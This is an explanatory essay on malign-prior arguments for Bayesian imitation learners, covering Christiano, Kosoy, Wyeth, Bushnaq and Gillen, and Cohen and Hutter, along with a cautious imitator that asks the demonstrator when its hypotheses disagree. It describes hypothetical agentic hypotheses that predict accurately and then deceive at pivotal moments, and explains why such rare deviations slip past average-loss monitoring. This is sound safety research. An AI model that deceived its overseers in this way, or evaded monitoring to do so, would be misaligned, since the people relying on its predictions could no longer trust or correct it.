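These figures are for a single rival, but the brain hypothesis has to overtake every rival, and it can overtake a crude model of the person long before it overtakes a more detailed one. A more detailed rival has a smaller gap, but may also make smaller errors. If the gap is only $10^{11}$ bits and the advantage is 0.0001 bits per observation, the odds aren't even until $10^{15}$ observations, ten times as many as in the example.

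### How many errors does the theorem permit?

In the earlier example with a 20-bit hypothesis, the imitator's prediction could be off by 0.1 or more on at most 693 expected rounds. For a $10^{12}$-bit hypothesis, the limit on the total expected divergence is about $6.9\times10^{11}$ nats, and the corresponding number of rounds is

$$\frac{10^{12}\ln 2}{0.02}\approx3.5\times10^{13}.$$

That is slightly more than the number of tokens in V4-Pro's training data, so an imitator could be off by 0.1 on every one of those tokens without violating the theorem.

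If the demonstrator is deterministic and the imitator guesses the most probable action, the limit on wrong guesses rises from twenty to a trillion.

### Why the predictions may be good anyway

The error bound is only an upper limit, so the imitator may predict well long before the brain hypothesis has much influence. The bound for demonstrators outside the prior also applies here. It adds an approximation's length to that approximation's total divergence from the demonstrator, so a short approximation can give a much lower limit than the brain hypothesis does.

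Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (Goodfire AI, September 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a learner that a computer could run in principle. (SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory.) The learner considers every program of exactly $N$ bits, gives them equal weight, and stops any program that exceeds fixed limits on time and memory.

The learner still gives simple rules more weight, even though every program starts with the same weight. If a rule takes $K$ bits to write, the remaining $N-K$ bits can be anything, so at least $2^{N-K}$ of the $2^N$ programs express that rule. Together they have a weight of at least $2^{-K}$. The learner therefore predicts about as well as any efficient predictor in the set, with at most $K$ bits of extra loss in total, where $K$ is the length of that predictor. This bound still holds if the requests change, though the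 efficient predictor's errors may increase.

Consider an approximation of a person that takes $10^9$ bits to specify and has an average divergence of 0.01 bits per observation. After $n$ observations, the imitator's average divergence is at most

$$\frac{10^9}{n}+0.01\ \text{bits}.$$

This is 0.02 bits after $10^{11}$ observations and 0.011 bits after $10^{12}$. At 0.011 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that the imitator's probabilities differ from the demonstrator's by at most about six percentage points on average. A brain hypothesis of $10^{12}$ bits would by then still have about 99% of its original handicap. If the only aim is to write plausible emails or recommend restaurants in her style, the brain hypothesis's low weight may never matter.

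The mathematics doesn't guarantee that such an approximation exists. Goodfire AI's post says that feasible amounts of computation work pretty well on many real prediction problems. Bushnaq doesn't know why, but suggests it is connected to how well much of the world lends itself to abstraction. Language models are encouraging evidence. V4-Pro can continue text by a great many people, though its 1.6 trillion parameters are about 1% of the number of synapses in one person's neocortex.

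### Rare errors hardly affect the average

The average reveals little about a rival that matches the demonstrator nearly all the time. Suppose the rival's prior weight is $2^{100}$ times the brain hypothesis's, which is a lead of 100 bits. The rival gives the same probabilities as the brain except on a few rounds, when the demonstrator is certain to take a particular action and the rival gives that action a probability of only 1/1,024. Each of these rounds reduces the rival's lead by 10 bits.

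After nine deviations, the odds still favor the rival by about a thousand to one. The tenth makes them even, and the eleventh makes them a thousand to one against the rival. So the rival can deviate about ten times before it loses its lead, and each time, an imitator that samples from the mixture will almost certainly do something the demonstrator wouldn't do.

Those ten deviations add only $10^{-12}$ bits to the average loss over $10^{14}$ observations. If the loss varies by about one bit from one observation to the next, chance shifts the average by around $10^{-7}$ bits, which is 100,000 times as much. Checking for individual large losses would work better, but it would reveal an error only after the imitator had made it. People also sometimes do unlikely things, so a large loss doesn't prove that the leading hypothesis is wrong.

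A larger head start allows more of these errors. A rival that is $10^{12}$ bits ahead can make 100 billion deviations, losing 10 bits on each, before its lead is gone. Over a data set the size of V4-Pro's, that is about one deviation in every 330 observations. Errors that frequent would be easy to notice, though, so most of the danger comes from much rarer ones.

The rival can deviate more often when the imitator also acts, because only the demonstrator's actions count as evidence about her. A deviation on a round when the imitator acts does not lower the rival's posterior weight. If the imitator acts on 99 rounds out of 100, and the rival's deviations are equally likely to fall on any round, the demonstrator will contradict only one deviation in 100. The rival could then make about 1,000 deviations before losing the advantage of its higher prior weight.

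The need to specify *when* to deviate limits some rivals. Specifying ten arbitrary rounds out of $10^{14}$ takes about 440 bits, far more than the 100-bit advantage. A rival can keep its advantage only if a short rule, such as "whenever a client asks about a funeral", picks out the rounds, or if the rival can compute which rounds are important.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) makes a similar point about hypotheses in which somebody interferes with the data at pivotal moments. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so a learner should eventually conclude that nobody is interfering. But this happens very slowly, and Wyeth concedes that fear of interference could affect the learner for many years, particularly around important moments.

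A rival hypothesis can cause this kind of trouble without having goals. While clients ask only about restaurants, the brain hypothesis gains no weight relative to a simple model that fails only on medical emergencies. If clients began to ask about emergencies, the imitator could lose up to the whole prior gap in additional bits before the brain hypothesis caught up, unless some intermediate hypothesis handled emergencies well enough to take over first. A simple model makes errors wherever it lacks detail, whereas an agentic hypothesis could save its errors for the rounds when they would most advance its goals.

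### Do the error bounds rule out such hypotheses?

Bushnaq and another researcher, Jeremy Gillen, argued about this in the comments on Wyeth's post (dated 4 April 2025 in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject). The post was about Paul Christiano's claim that Solomonoff's prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses containing hostile reasoners. Bushnaq was unconvinced. He suggested considering a computable learner instead, with limits on program length and running time, and pointed out that it would make only $K$ bits more error than any efficient predictor of complexity $K$.

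Gillen replied that a limit on running time would usually exclude the true universe, because computing it takes so long. The remaining programs then wouldn't correspond to scientific hypotheses. The learner would work only because it had searched a vast number of programs and found one that predicts well, and that program might itself be a better learner with a more sensible prior.

Bushnaq was happy with any computable predictor that worked, and said that most of science also uses approximations to reduce computation. *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies* contains much of the exchange that followed. Besides accuracy, Gillen wanted a predictor to generalise well, have no goals of its own, and not choose its predictions for their effects on the world. He asked how anyone could know that a program had these properties if it wasn't meant to describe reality. Bushnaq answered that they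 could know because "we have the prediction error bounds."

Gillen thought the bounds were asymptotic or concerned only averages, and so couldn't exclude a program with goals. Such a program could predict accurately for any length of time before making a false prediction that helped it. It could also make false predictions about the results of actions that nobody was likely to take. He said he might pay \$400 for a post explaining why the bounds ruled this out.

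Bushnaq pointed out that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, not just the average. Gillen said that he knew the bound, but that programs with goals could also have very low total error, well below the bound.

Bushnaq is right that the bound holds after any number of observations, not just in the limit, and it counts every error. But Gillen has the stronger case when the demonstrator is as complex as a brain. Ten deviations at 10 bits each add up to 100 bits, and a bound of $10^{12}$ bits can't exclude them. If some efficient predictor of the demonstrator took only 15 bits to specify, the imitator could lose at most 15 bits more than that predictor, which would rule out even two such deviations. The bound can therefore rule out a few disastrous errors only when a very short program predicts the demonstrator well, including on the rounds where those errors would occur.

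Bushnaq also acknowledged that his argument assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas a program on a real computer might interfere with the hardware.

He had a separate reason for doubting that a general-purpose learner would come to dominate the posterior. A learner that runs some predictor as part of itself is almost never the shortest way to write that predictor. Gillen replied that in a moderately complex world, many kinds of learner have shorter descriptions than the world does. Such a learner doesn't have to contain the predictor at the start, because it can work out the predictor from the data.

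While the inner learner is working out the brain, though, it predicts badly and loses weight. If it used the same prior as the imitator, learning a brain that takes $10^{12}$ bits to specify could lower its weight by about $10^{12}$ bits, which would cancel the advantage of its short description. It has a clear lead over the brain hypothesis only if its prior makes the brain easier to learn. For example, an inner learner of a million bits might encode enough about how brains develop to need only $9\times10^{11}$ bits for this one. Its description and learning errors would then total nearly $10^{11}$ bits less than the description of the brain hypothesis, so it could make about ten billion deviations at 10 bits each before losing its lead.

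## Which hypotheses could outrank honest imitation?

A compact learner could outrank the brain hypothesis if its prior made brains much easier to learn. Nothing in that calculation gives the learner any goals. Kosoy's 2022 argument offers a reason to expect that it would have them:

1. A brain has a very high description complexity, so a hypothesis that models it directly has a very low prior weight.
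2. Brains are complex but not random. Facts about evolution and the wider world help to predict some of their features.
3. A complete model of the world with the brain inside it could use those facts, but it would take too much computation and would need long bridge rules.
4. A compact reasoner could use the same facts more cheaply.
5. A reasoner that sophisticated must be an agent, because in infra-Bayesian theories knowing and acting can't be fully separated.
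6. The prior therefore favours agentic hypotheses over the honest-imitation hypothesis.

The claims up to the compact reasoner are about bits and how much computation is needed, so someone could in principle settle them by counting. Counting synapses would not settle the claim about agency, because that claim is about what sophisticated reasoning requires.

Kosoy describes the result from the imitator's point of view. The imitator at first expects a world that is simple and easy to compute, but the one it observes seems to be neither, so it concludes that a fairly simple "deity" made the world this way for the deity's own purposes. Kosoy posted the argument the same day some of the ideas came to her, and warned that she would normally have spent a few days looking for flaws.

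### How many bits could knowledge of the world save?

Knowing why brains are the way they are could make the description of one much shorter. A participant in the same discussion gave the example of evolution favouring brains that use energy efficiently. Long connections use more energy, so most synapses should join nearby neurons. Naming each synapse's target could then take 20 bits instead of 34, saving about $2.3\times10^{15}$ bits over the whole neocortex.

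But the honest brain hypothesis can use this regularity too. It needs some code that ranks neurons by distance, and it doesn't have to encode why the connections are short. A reasoner has the advantage only where deriving a regularity takes fewer bits than specifying it directly.

The genome, which holds the instructions for a brain's inborn design in about $6\times10^9$ bits, gives a rough idea of how large this advantage could be. If the honest hypothesis could store the genome and simulate development within the imitator's computing limit, a reasoner that derived the whole inborn design from general principles would save only about $6\times10^9$ bits over it. If development takes too much computation, the honest hypothesis has to store more of the finished brain, and the reasoner could save much more. Neither can derive from evolution what one travel agent has learned since birth.

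Simulating the entire world that produced the travel agent's brain would also be honest, but it would take too long to run to be included in any realistic bounded prior. Kosoy's other objection, which she explained on AXRP, is that this approach needs long bridge rules. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations are short, but those equations describe things like quantum fields, not what a camera will record. A learner whose hypotheses must predict its own observations also needs a rule for translating the physics into those observations, and that rule is neither short nor elegant. To imitate the travel agent, the learner would need a rule that finds her in the physical record and specifies which of her movements count as a "yes".

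Learners of this kind can also assign too much probability to strange hypotheses. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over a camera, so every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd because nothing in physics singles out that camera, but the learner needs only a few extra bits to describe it, since "all pixels black" is a very simple event in terms of what the learner observes. Kosoy adds that such a learner can't express the theory of evolution as an explanation of its own existence, because its hypotheses concern only its observations.

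She suggested that avoiding long bridge rules might save a hundred bits, which would multiply a hypothesis's weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, easily enough to decide between two short hypotheses. But even the lowest estimate of a brain's description complexity is about $7\times10^9$ bits, so a hundred bits is negligible by comparison. For a bounded imitator, then, the full world model fails mainly because it takes too long to run. Bridge rules matter much more when computation is unlimited.

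The participant who mentioned energy also restated Kosoy's argument without infra-Bayesianism. At some point, an imitator can improve only by using facts about the world to infer facts about people. But a full account of how evolution, culture and education lead to what a person says is extremely complex. It would be simpler to learn that people use several strategies, such as deduction, searching visual memory and drawing analogies, and then to search for the one that best fits the situation.

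This version is easier to accept, partly because it is a weaker claim. The search optimises only the fit between a strategy and a situation, and this does not favour wrong predictions. Another participant doubted that a simple reasoner could run on little enough computation, since simple methods of finding good answers, such as training neural networks, tend to use a lot of it. Kosoy expected the additional computation to be small compared with that needed to emulate a brain.

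### Does the reasoner have to be an agent?

An ordinary Bayesian learner updates its probabilities on the evidence without reference to its goals, which matter only when it chooses an action. An infra-Bayesian agent judges a plan by its worst case over a set of distributions, and the way it updates depends on its goals.

For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the player that it isn't yellow. She can now bet on red or black, and wins \$1 if she is right.

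Suppose she had also been promised \$1 if the ball turned out to be yellow. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with probability exactly 2/3, because it pays on every ball that isn't red. A plan to bet on red wins with probability only 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls, so black is the better plan. Without the promise, betting on red wins with probability 1/3, while betting on black might never win, so red is better. In both cases she learns that the ball isn't yellow and faces the same choice, yet her best choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. For an ordinary Bayesian, the promised dollar adds the same amount to the value of both plans, so it doesn't affect which is better.

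An infra-Bayesian agent that sticks to its best plan must therefore keep track of the stakes as well as the evidence. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory, connects knowledge and action in a different way. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside, and the agent searches each one for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that its code receives there. It more or less ignores worlds in which its code never runs.

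These are good reasons to think that such a reasoner needs *some* way of scoring outcomes, but not that it cares about anything beyond its next prediction. The infra-Bayesian imitator that gave the travel agent's yes a probability of 0.45 was minimising its worst-case log-loss. Its only "goal" was a good score on the next answer, and an agent with that goal would be a good imitator.

Kosoy's argument could still work if most of the prior weight went to reasoners with goals other than accurate prediction. Suppose that giving a reasoner the goal "predict accurately" takes 50 bits. The weights of all possible goals add up to at most one, so the other goals could together have up to $2^{50}$ times the weight of this one. But a reasoner with another goal will predict accurately only if it believes that this helps it get what it wants. It therefore needs beliefs about what its predictions cause,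 and those also take bits.

The theories also describe how an ideal learner can get guarantees when the truth lies outside its prior, but they don't prove that every system that can infer facts about brains must work this way. A statistical model fitted to thousands of brain scans could capture many of the same regularities without pursuing any goal. Kosoy writes that the two theories "suggest" that this level of sophistication requires some entanglement.

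Her conclusion depends heavily on this premise. If an agentic hypothesis consists of a good predictor and a set of aims, deleting the aims leaves a shorter hypothesis that makes the same predictions, except for the malign ones. A simplicity prior gives the shorter hypothesis more weight. The agentic one can dominate only if the predictor doesn't work without aims, or if the harmless aims take more bits to specify than the harmful ones.

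### Imitating an optimiser and optimising in order to imitate

Kosoy was answering a question about whether imitation or optimization comes first inside an AI system. Christiano called the first possibility "imitation upstream of optimization". In this case, a system that imitates a travel agent plans trips only because she does. In the other case, the system has its own ability to search and plan, and uses it to work out what she would do. If we trained the first kind of system on someone who chose trips at random, training would not require it to learn planning, whereas the second kind would still search for the best prediction.

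Christiano cited as evidence that people could get the language models of 2022 to solve problems much more easily by having them imitate human problem-solving than by setting up situations where they had to solve a hard problem to predict a person. He expected most systems to be a messier mix of the two. He saw each more capable system that imitated human problem-solving as weak evidence that the change would come later than Kosoy's side of the debate expected.

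Someone else in the discussion thought the order was obvious, since superhuman behaviour requires optimisation. The reply was that imitation could be superhuman before any system had aims of its own. A system could imitate ordinary people very fast, imitate people with enhanced abilities, or make plans using an imitated person as one component.

Two participants found the distinction confusing, because a system that imitates an optimiser is also an optimiser. One of them preferred to ask instead how a system generalises and how simple its goals are. That may be a better way to describe a finished system, but for a Bayesian imitator the order separates the honest-imitation hypothesis from the agentic ones, and the prior gives them different weights.

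Kosoy answered that systems would start to optimise in order to imitate before they could do anything as sophisticated as inferring facts about brains from their wider context, but she couldn't yet turn this into a concrete milestone.

A system can appear to pass such a test by imitation. Scientists have written a great deal about how the need to save energy shaped the brain, and a system could explain this well by copying them, without working anything out. A useful test would have to require inferences that nobody had written down. And if the premise about agency is wrong, a system could pass without acquiring any aims.

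### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Christiano argued in 2016 that agentic hypotheses could dominate the universal prior, which puts no limit on computation. In his argument, these hypotheses don't have to specify an agent directly, because agents evolve inside them. The disagreement about his argument is therefore almost entirely about how many bits it takes to specify the hypotheses.

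*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a problem close to imitation, in which a human thinks in a sealed room for a year and people use a learner with the universal prior to predict what the human will produce. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four ways a program could predict what a person types. It could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

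Since running time costs nothing, simulating the universe might take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, whose initial conditions are more complicated. But the program must also pick out this person's typing from everything else in the universe. This is where bridge rules enter, and they could make up most of the program's length. The rest of the argument describes how other beings could provide a shortcut:

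1. A very short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings discover that their physics is simple. They realise that a short program could simulate their universe and output whatever happens at some particular place in it.
3. They find the places that are easiest to specify and take control of them. A program that reads from one of these places needs only a short bridge rule.
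4. They work out where, in other universes, someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and they write copies of that learner's data in the places they control.
5. A program that simulates the beings and reads what they write now predicts the data correctly, so it gains weight as the learner updates.
6. At a crucial moment, the beings write something false that serves their own ends.

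Christiano later used the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, to explain the shortcut. If our physics were the Game of Life, data on a hard drive would be a complicated moving pattern spread over a vast number of cells, and a program would need many extra instructions to read it. A civilisation that knew the rules of its world could arrange for the same data to appear in one fixed cell, one bit per time step. It could also write the data in many places at once, so that many reading rules would find it.

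Xu estimates that a program for a universe of this kind could take around 16 bytes, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. In the most favourable programming language, the rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule about where to read. The starting pattern is the most speculative part, because nobody has shown that one of that size would work.

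The beings can also concentrate on the learners they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the beings can raise the probability of the data they copy by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits.

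Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then deceive without being longer than one that only predicts correctly. The beings think of the deception themselves, so neither the plan nor its timing has to be written into the program. This gives the malign hypothesis an advantage over an ordinary rival that has to specify when it will deviate.

### Is it simpler to leave the beings out?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the beings are an unnecessary intermediate step. In Christiano's account, the beings choose what to copy from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit. A program could sample from that distribution directly. Let $B$ be the bits it takes to specify a universe of beings who sample from the distribution, and $I$ the bits it takes to specify the distribution itself. Let $c$ be the bits needed to pick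 out our world, and the source of the learner's data within it. The lengths of the two hypotheses are then

$$\text{beings who sample: } B+c,\qquad\qquad \text{direct sampling: } I+c .$$

The term $c$ is the same in both, because the beings are no more likely to choose the right world and the right person than the direct program is. When Christiano first motivated the argument, he treated the need to specify where the data come from as a weakness of the honest hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter think this was a mistake, because the beings have to specify that too. The comparison depends only on whether $I$ is smaller than $B$, and Cohen and Hutter believe it is much smaller.

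In an exchange with Christiano in 2021, Cohen had put numbers on a comparison of this kind.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet output anything when they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which place the program reads | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy the data of important learners | 15 | 8–35 |
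| They decide to deceive the learner later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the beings | 96 | |
| Direct sampling | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, direct sampling is 66 bits shorter, so it has about $7\times10^{19}$ times as much weight. The largest item reflects Cohen's main objection, that beings inside a simulation can't observe which part of their world the program outputs.

Christiano thought that the beings could deal with this by controlling many places at once, and that a signal they had designed to be easy to find would take fewer bits to specify than "an important learner". The two decisions in the table add up to 20 bits, so only about one civilisation in a million would make the attempt, which he found surprisingly low. Cohen later reduced the 40 bits to 25. Nobody knows how to measure the few dozen bits in dispute, and his ranges allow either conclusion. The low ends for the beings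 add up to 47 bits and the high end for direct sampling is 100, though he expected errors in the estimates to be correlated.

Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings really were the simpler explanation, we should believe that they are responsible for our own observations. Wyeth explains in the post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why this kind of point no longer seems decisive. Wyeth had thought that a learner with the universal prior was reasoning correctly, so if it gave the beings serious weight, we should too. But the universal prior does not favor hypotheses in which the learner is itself a program running on a computer inside the world. We know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it. A learner without this knowledge may assign low probability to its own situation and accept explanations for it that we would reject.

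Wyeth calls the beings' universe Adversaria and the learner's universe Predictoria. An honest hypothesis has to specify why the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The beings in Adversaria only want to influence decision-makers, so most of this specification follows from their goal and needs no extra bits. An honest hypothesis could narrow down the source in the same way by directly specifying "a place with intelligent life". Wyeth isn't sure whether this takes more bits than the physics of Adversaria, but doesn't expect it to take many more. Cohen and Hutter make a similar comparison between $I$ and $B$, but are more confident in their answer.

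The beings would also have to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time could take many bits. They would need enough computing power to run many simulations, and they would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. If several such civilisations exist, they may need to coordinate. Wyeth thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

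A bounded imitator couldn't run any of these universes long enough for life to evolve. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems people will end up building. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the part about Solomonoff induction isn't essential and a more general argument can replace it. Even so, an argument about a bounded imitator needs a source of agents that doesn't involve simulating their evolution.

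Kosoy's argument includes an agent in the hypothesis from the start. Specifying the agent takes far more than Xu's 16 bytes, but it could also shorten the hypothesis far more, because it could reduce the description of the brain as well as the bridge rules. The counterpart to Cohen and Hutter's reply is to keep the agent's method of predicting the brain and leave out the agent. Whether that reply succeeds against Christiano's beings depends on how many bits each option takes, but for Kosoy's reasoner it depends on whether the method works without an agent to use it.

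### Would an agent inside the imitator work against it?

Cohen and Hutter consider several other arguments that imitation could lead to disaster, and their answers mostly concern agency. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would be a terrible imitation of any human, so they want careful support for each step of any argument that this would happen.

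One such story, which they attribute to Krueger (2019), is that optimal behaviour is often simpler to describe than human behaviour. Suppose the travel agent has always booked the cheapest flight. The rule "minimise the price" is much shorter than a description of how she searches for flights, so an imitator might adopt it and then minimise prices by means she would never consider. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to account for all the data. A hypothesis on which she behaves like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few is more complicated than one on which she is always human. And if optimal behaviour includes taking over the world to secure the cheapest flight, no human has ever behaved optimally in any situation.

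This makes the hypothesis unlikely but doesn't eliminate it. By Cohen's own theorem with Bengio and colleagues, a hypothesis keeps a small share of the weight if it copies her until something new happens and then starts to optimise. An optimiser could exploit that share.

Yudkowsky made another argument in 2023, about imitation that comes before optimisation. An imitator of people who plan must contain something that can plan, and that part might discover that controlling people best serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning procedure needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. It then outputs a plan, which has no effect unless something carries it out. To predict the travel agent, the imitator might compute which emails she would send to fill a hotel, but that doesn't send them. The procedure would be dangerous if its available actions were changes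 to its computer's memory, but the imitator has no reason to plan over those when predicting human planning. People also plan fairly lazily, so the imitator doesn't need a procedure that would use every available resource.

Yudkowsky's earlier argument, from 2008, is closer to Kosoy's. Predicting very well can require deciding what to attend to and what to think about next. Something that makes these decisions in order to predict well is pursuing a goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Cohen and Hutter accept, for the sake of argument, that such an inner agent could exist, and ask what it would believe about the effects of its choices.

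The agent could model its choices as affecting only the computation that produces the current prediction, or as affecting a particular computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything the agent has seen, because computers are built so that a computation has no visible effect on the world until it finishes. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first model is much simpler, so the agent will use it and won't try to influence anything outside that computation.

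Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent needs extra bits to connect its possible choices to its model of the world, even if it already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer, to predict people. That model covers only the choices the agent actually makes, but to compare possible choices, the agent must know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The connection is a kind of bridge rule for actions. Kosoy uses the extra bits that bridge rules require to argue that an honest model of the world takes many bits to specify, while Cohen and Hutter use them to argue that an inner agent would stay harmless.

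Their reply works well for an agent that only wants the current prediction to be accurate. It is less complete for an agent with a goal in the outside world, because that agent can't use the simpler model to work out how to achieve its goal. But the agent's description must then include both the outside goal and the longer model, which lowers its prior probability.

Cohen and Hutter use the same kind of reasoning against an agent that contains a separate model of the demonstrator and passes on the model's predictions until it is time to deceive. Until then, the agent only approves what the model has computed, so a preference for simplicity should favor a hypothesis that replaces the agent with something that always approves. This is a strong objection to an agent added on top of an honest imitator, but it doesn't apply to Kosoy's agent, whose own reasoning produces the predictions. Removing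 that agent would also remove the imitation.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also challenges the claim that an agent must use extra bits to model the outside world. A physicalist agent starts with a description of the world and locates itself there by looking for its own source code, so it doesn't need a separate bridge rule for each world it considers. Cohen and Hutter maintain that no account of how agents fit into the world can remove the need to specify inputs and outputs. On AXRP, Kosoy said that she and Appel were still a little confused about whether ordinary agents could discover physicalism for themselves. AIXI couldn't discover it unaided, because the hypothesis would have to include AIXI's source code, which is infinitely long. An agent with short source code that could run versions of that code on a computer might discover it. Any agent compact enough to outrank a brain would have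 a short program, so the length of its code wouldn't prevent the discovery.

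## Can a cautious learner or a different prior protect honest imitation?

An agentic hypothesis can do harm only if the imitator acts on its predictions. The imitator could therefore ask the demonstrator what to do whenever its main hypotheses disagree, instead of acting on the one with the most weight. Researchers have also proposed changing the prior so that agentic hypotheses start with less of an advantage.

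### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues built their 2022 imitator to ask in this way. At each step, it ranks the hypotheses by current weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and everything ranked above it. A smaller threshold $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses, which makes the imitator more cautious.

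For each action $a$, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, and takes the action with that probability:

$$\pi^i(a)=\min_{\nu\ \text{kept}}\nu(a),\qquad\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a).$$

When the kept hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one. The remainder, $\theta$, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

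After the travel agent has answered yes once, the imitator with $\alpha=0.1$ keeps hypotheses A, B and C, which give yes a probability of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It says yes with probability 1/3, never says no because C rules that out, and asks her with probability 2/3. If she then answers no, C drops out, and the imitator says yes, says no or asks with probability 1/3 each. If B is true, A's weight falls below 0.1 once her later answers include five more yeses than noes. From then on, the imitator uses B's probabilities and never asks again.

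The imitator could also stop asking too early. If the noes got three ahead of the yeses first, B would drop out and the imitator would follow A forever. It learns only from the demonstrator's actions, and it would never ask for another. The chance of stopping too early is about 12% with $\alpha=0.1$ and about 0.2% with $\alpha=0.001$.

As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. Counting the times it asks her, any action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as if she were acting alone, and so at most twice as likely. If she never cancels a booking, the imitator never does either, however much weight the other hypotheses have.

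Cohen and colleagues tried this on the full restaurant example, with three clients, four questions and $3^{12}$ (about half a million) hypotheses. A client leaves if some wrong set of probabilities fits the answers more than 100 times better than the right one. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked $487\pm53$ times in $2^{15}$ (32,768) steps across 20 random seeds, and no client left. Clients make requests on about three steps in eight, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of them alone.

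The threshold was low enough to keep some very unlikely hypotheses. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypothesis assigned a probability of 0.22 to a particular set of answers for the second client. A hypothesis with about one four-millionth of the weight assigned 0.11 to the same set, so the imitator used 0.11.

### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier formal work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't need that. They assume only that the true hypothesis has some positive prior weight $w$. With $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of actions, let

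$$S=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

| Theorem | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected total of $\theta^3$ over all steps | At most $S$ |
| 2 | Probability that the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis | At least $1-\alpha/w$ |
| 3 | Expected total of the cubed gap between the imitator's own action probabilities and the demonstrator's | At most $S/(1-\alpha/w)$ |
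| 4 | KL divergence of the first $t$ steps under the imitator from the same steps under the demonstrator | At most $\dfrac{S^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\log(1-\alpha/w)$ |
| 5 | Probability of a bad event in the first $t$ steps under the imitator | Tends to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does |

Theorems 3, 4 and 5 apply when the imitator always keeps the true hypothesis. Theorems 4 and 5 also require the environment and the demonstrator to react the same way no matter who picked the action.

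By Theorem 1, the imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. By Theorem 4, its average divergence per step tends to zero. This is the divergence that penalises the imitator for doing things the demonstrator wouldn't, which the ordinary convergence theorem leaves unlimited. Written out, the limit in Theorem 5 for an event with probability $p$ under the demonstrator is

$$\frac{t^2S}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2S}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

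The limits are very loose. If all the hypotheses in the restaurant example start with equal weight, $S$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the imitator asked fewer than 500 times. The limit in Theorem 5 falls below one, even after a single step, only if $p$ is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{16}}$. For one step, the simple argument that no action becomes more than twice as likely gives a far tighter limit. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ can be improved, and say their route to a proof was roundabout.

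Theorem 2 is tighter and has a short proof. On average, the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight never rises. When a positive quantity has this property, its chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. The imitator can drop the true hypothesis only if that hypothesis's weight falls below $\alpha$, so the reciprocal must have grown by a factor of more than $w/\alpha$. The chance of that is at most $\alpha/w$.

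The cautious imitator could also restrain a system that pursues reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing such a system when its policy diverges from the imitator's action probabilities. They sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Because the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, a policy's divergence from the demonstrator can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. The researchers had no tractable approximation with which to test the proposal.

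### Setting the threshold for a brain

The theorems are useful only if $\alpha$ is well below the true hypothesis's prior weight $w$. Cohen and colleagues suggest a few orders of magnitude below, but nobody knows $w$ for a human demonstrator, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the limit on asking grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$. For a brain hypothesis of $10^{12}$ bits, $1/w^4$ is $2^{4\times10^{12}}$.

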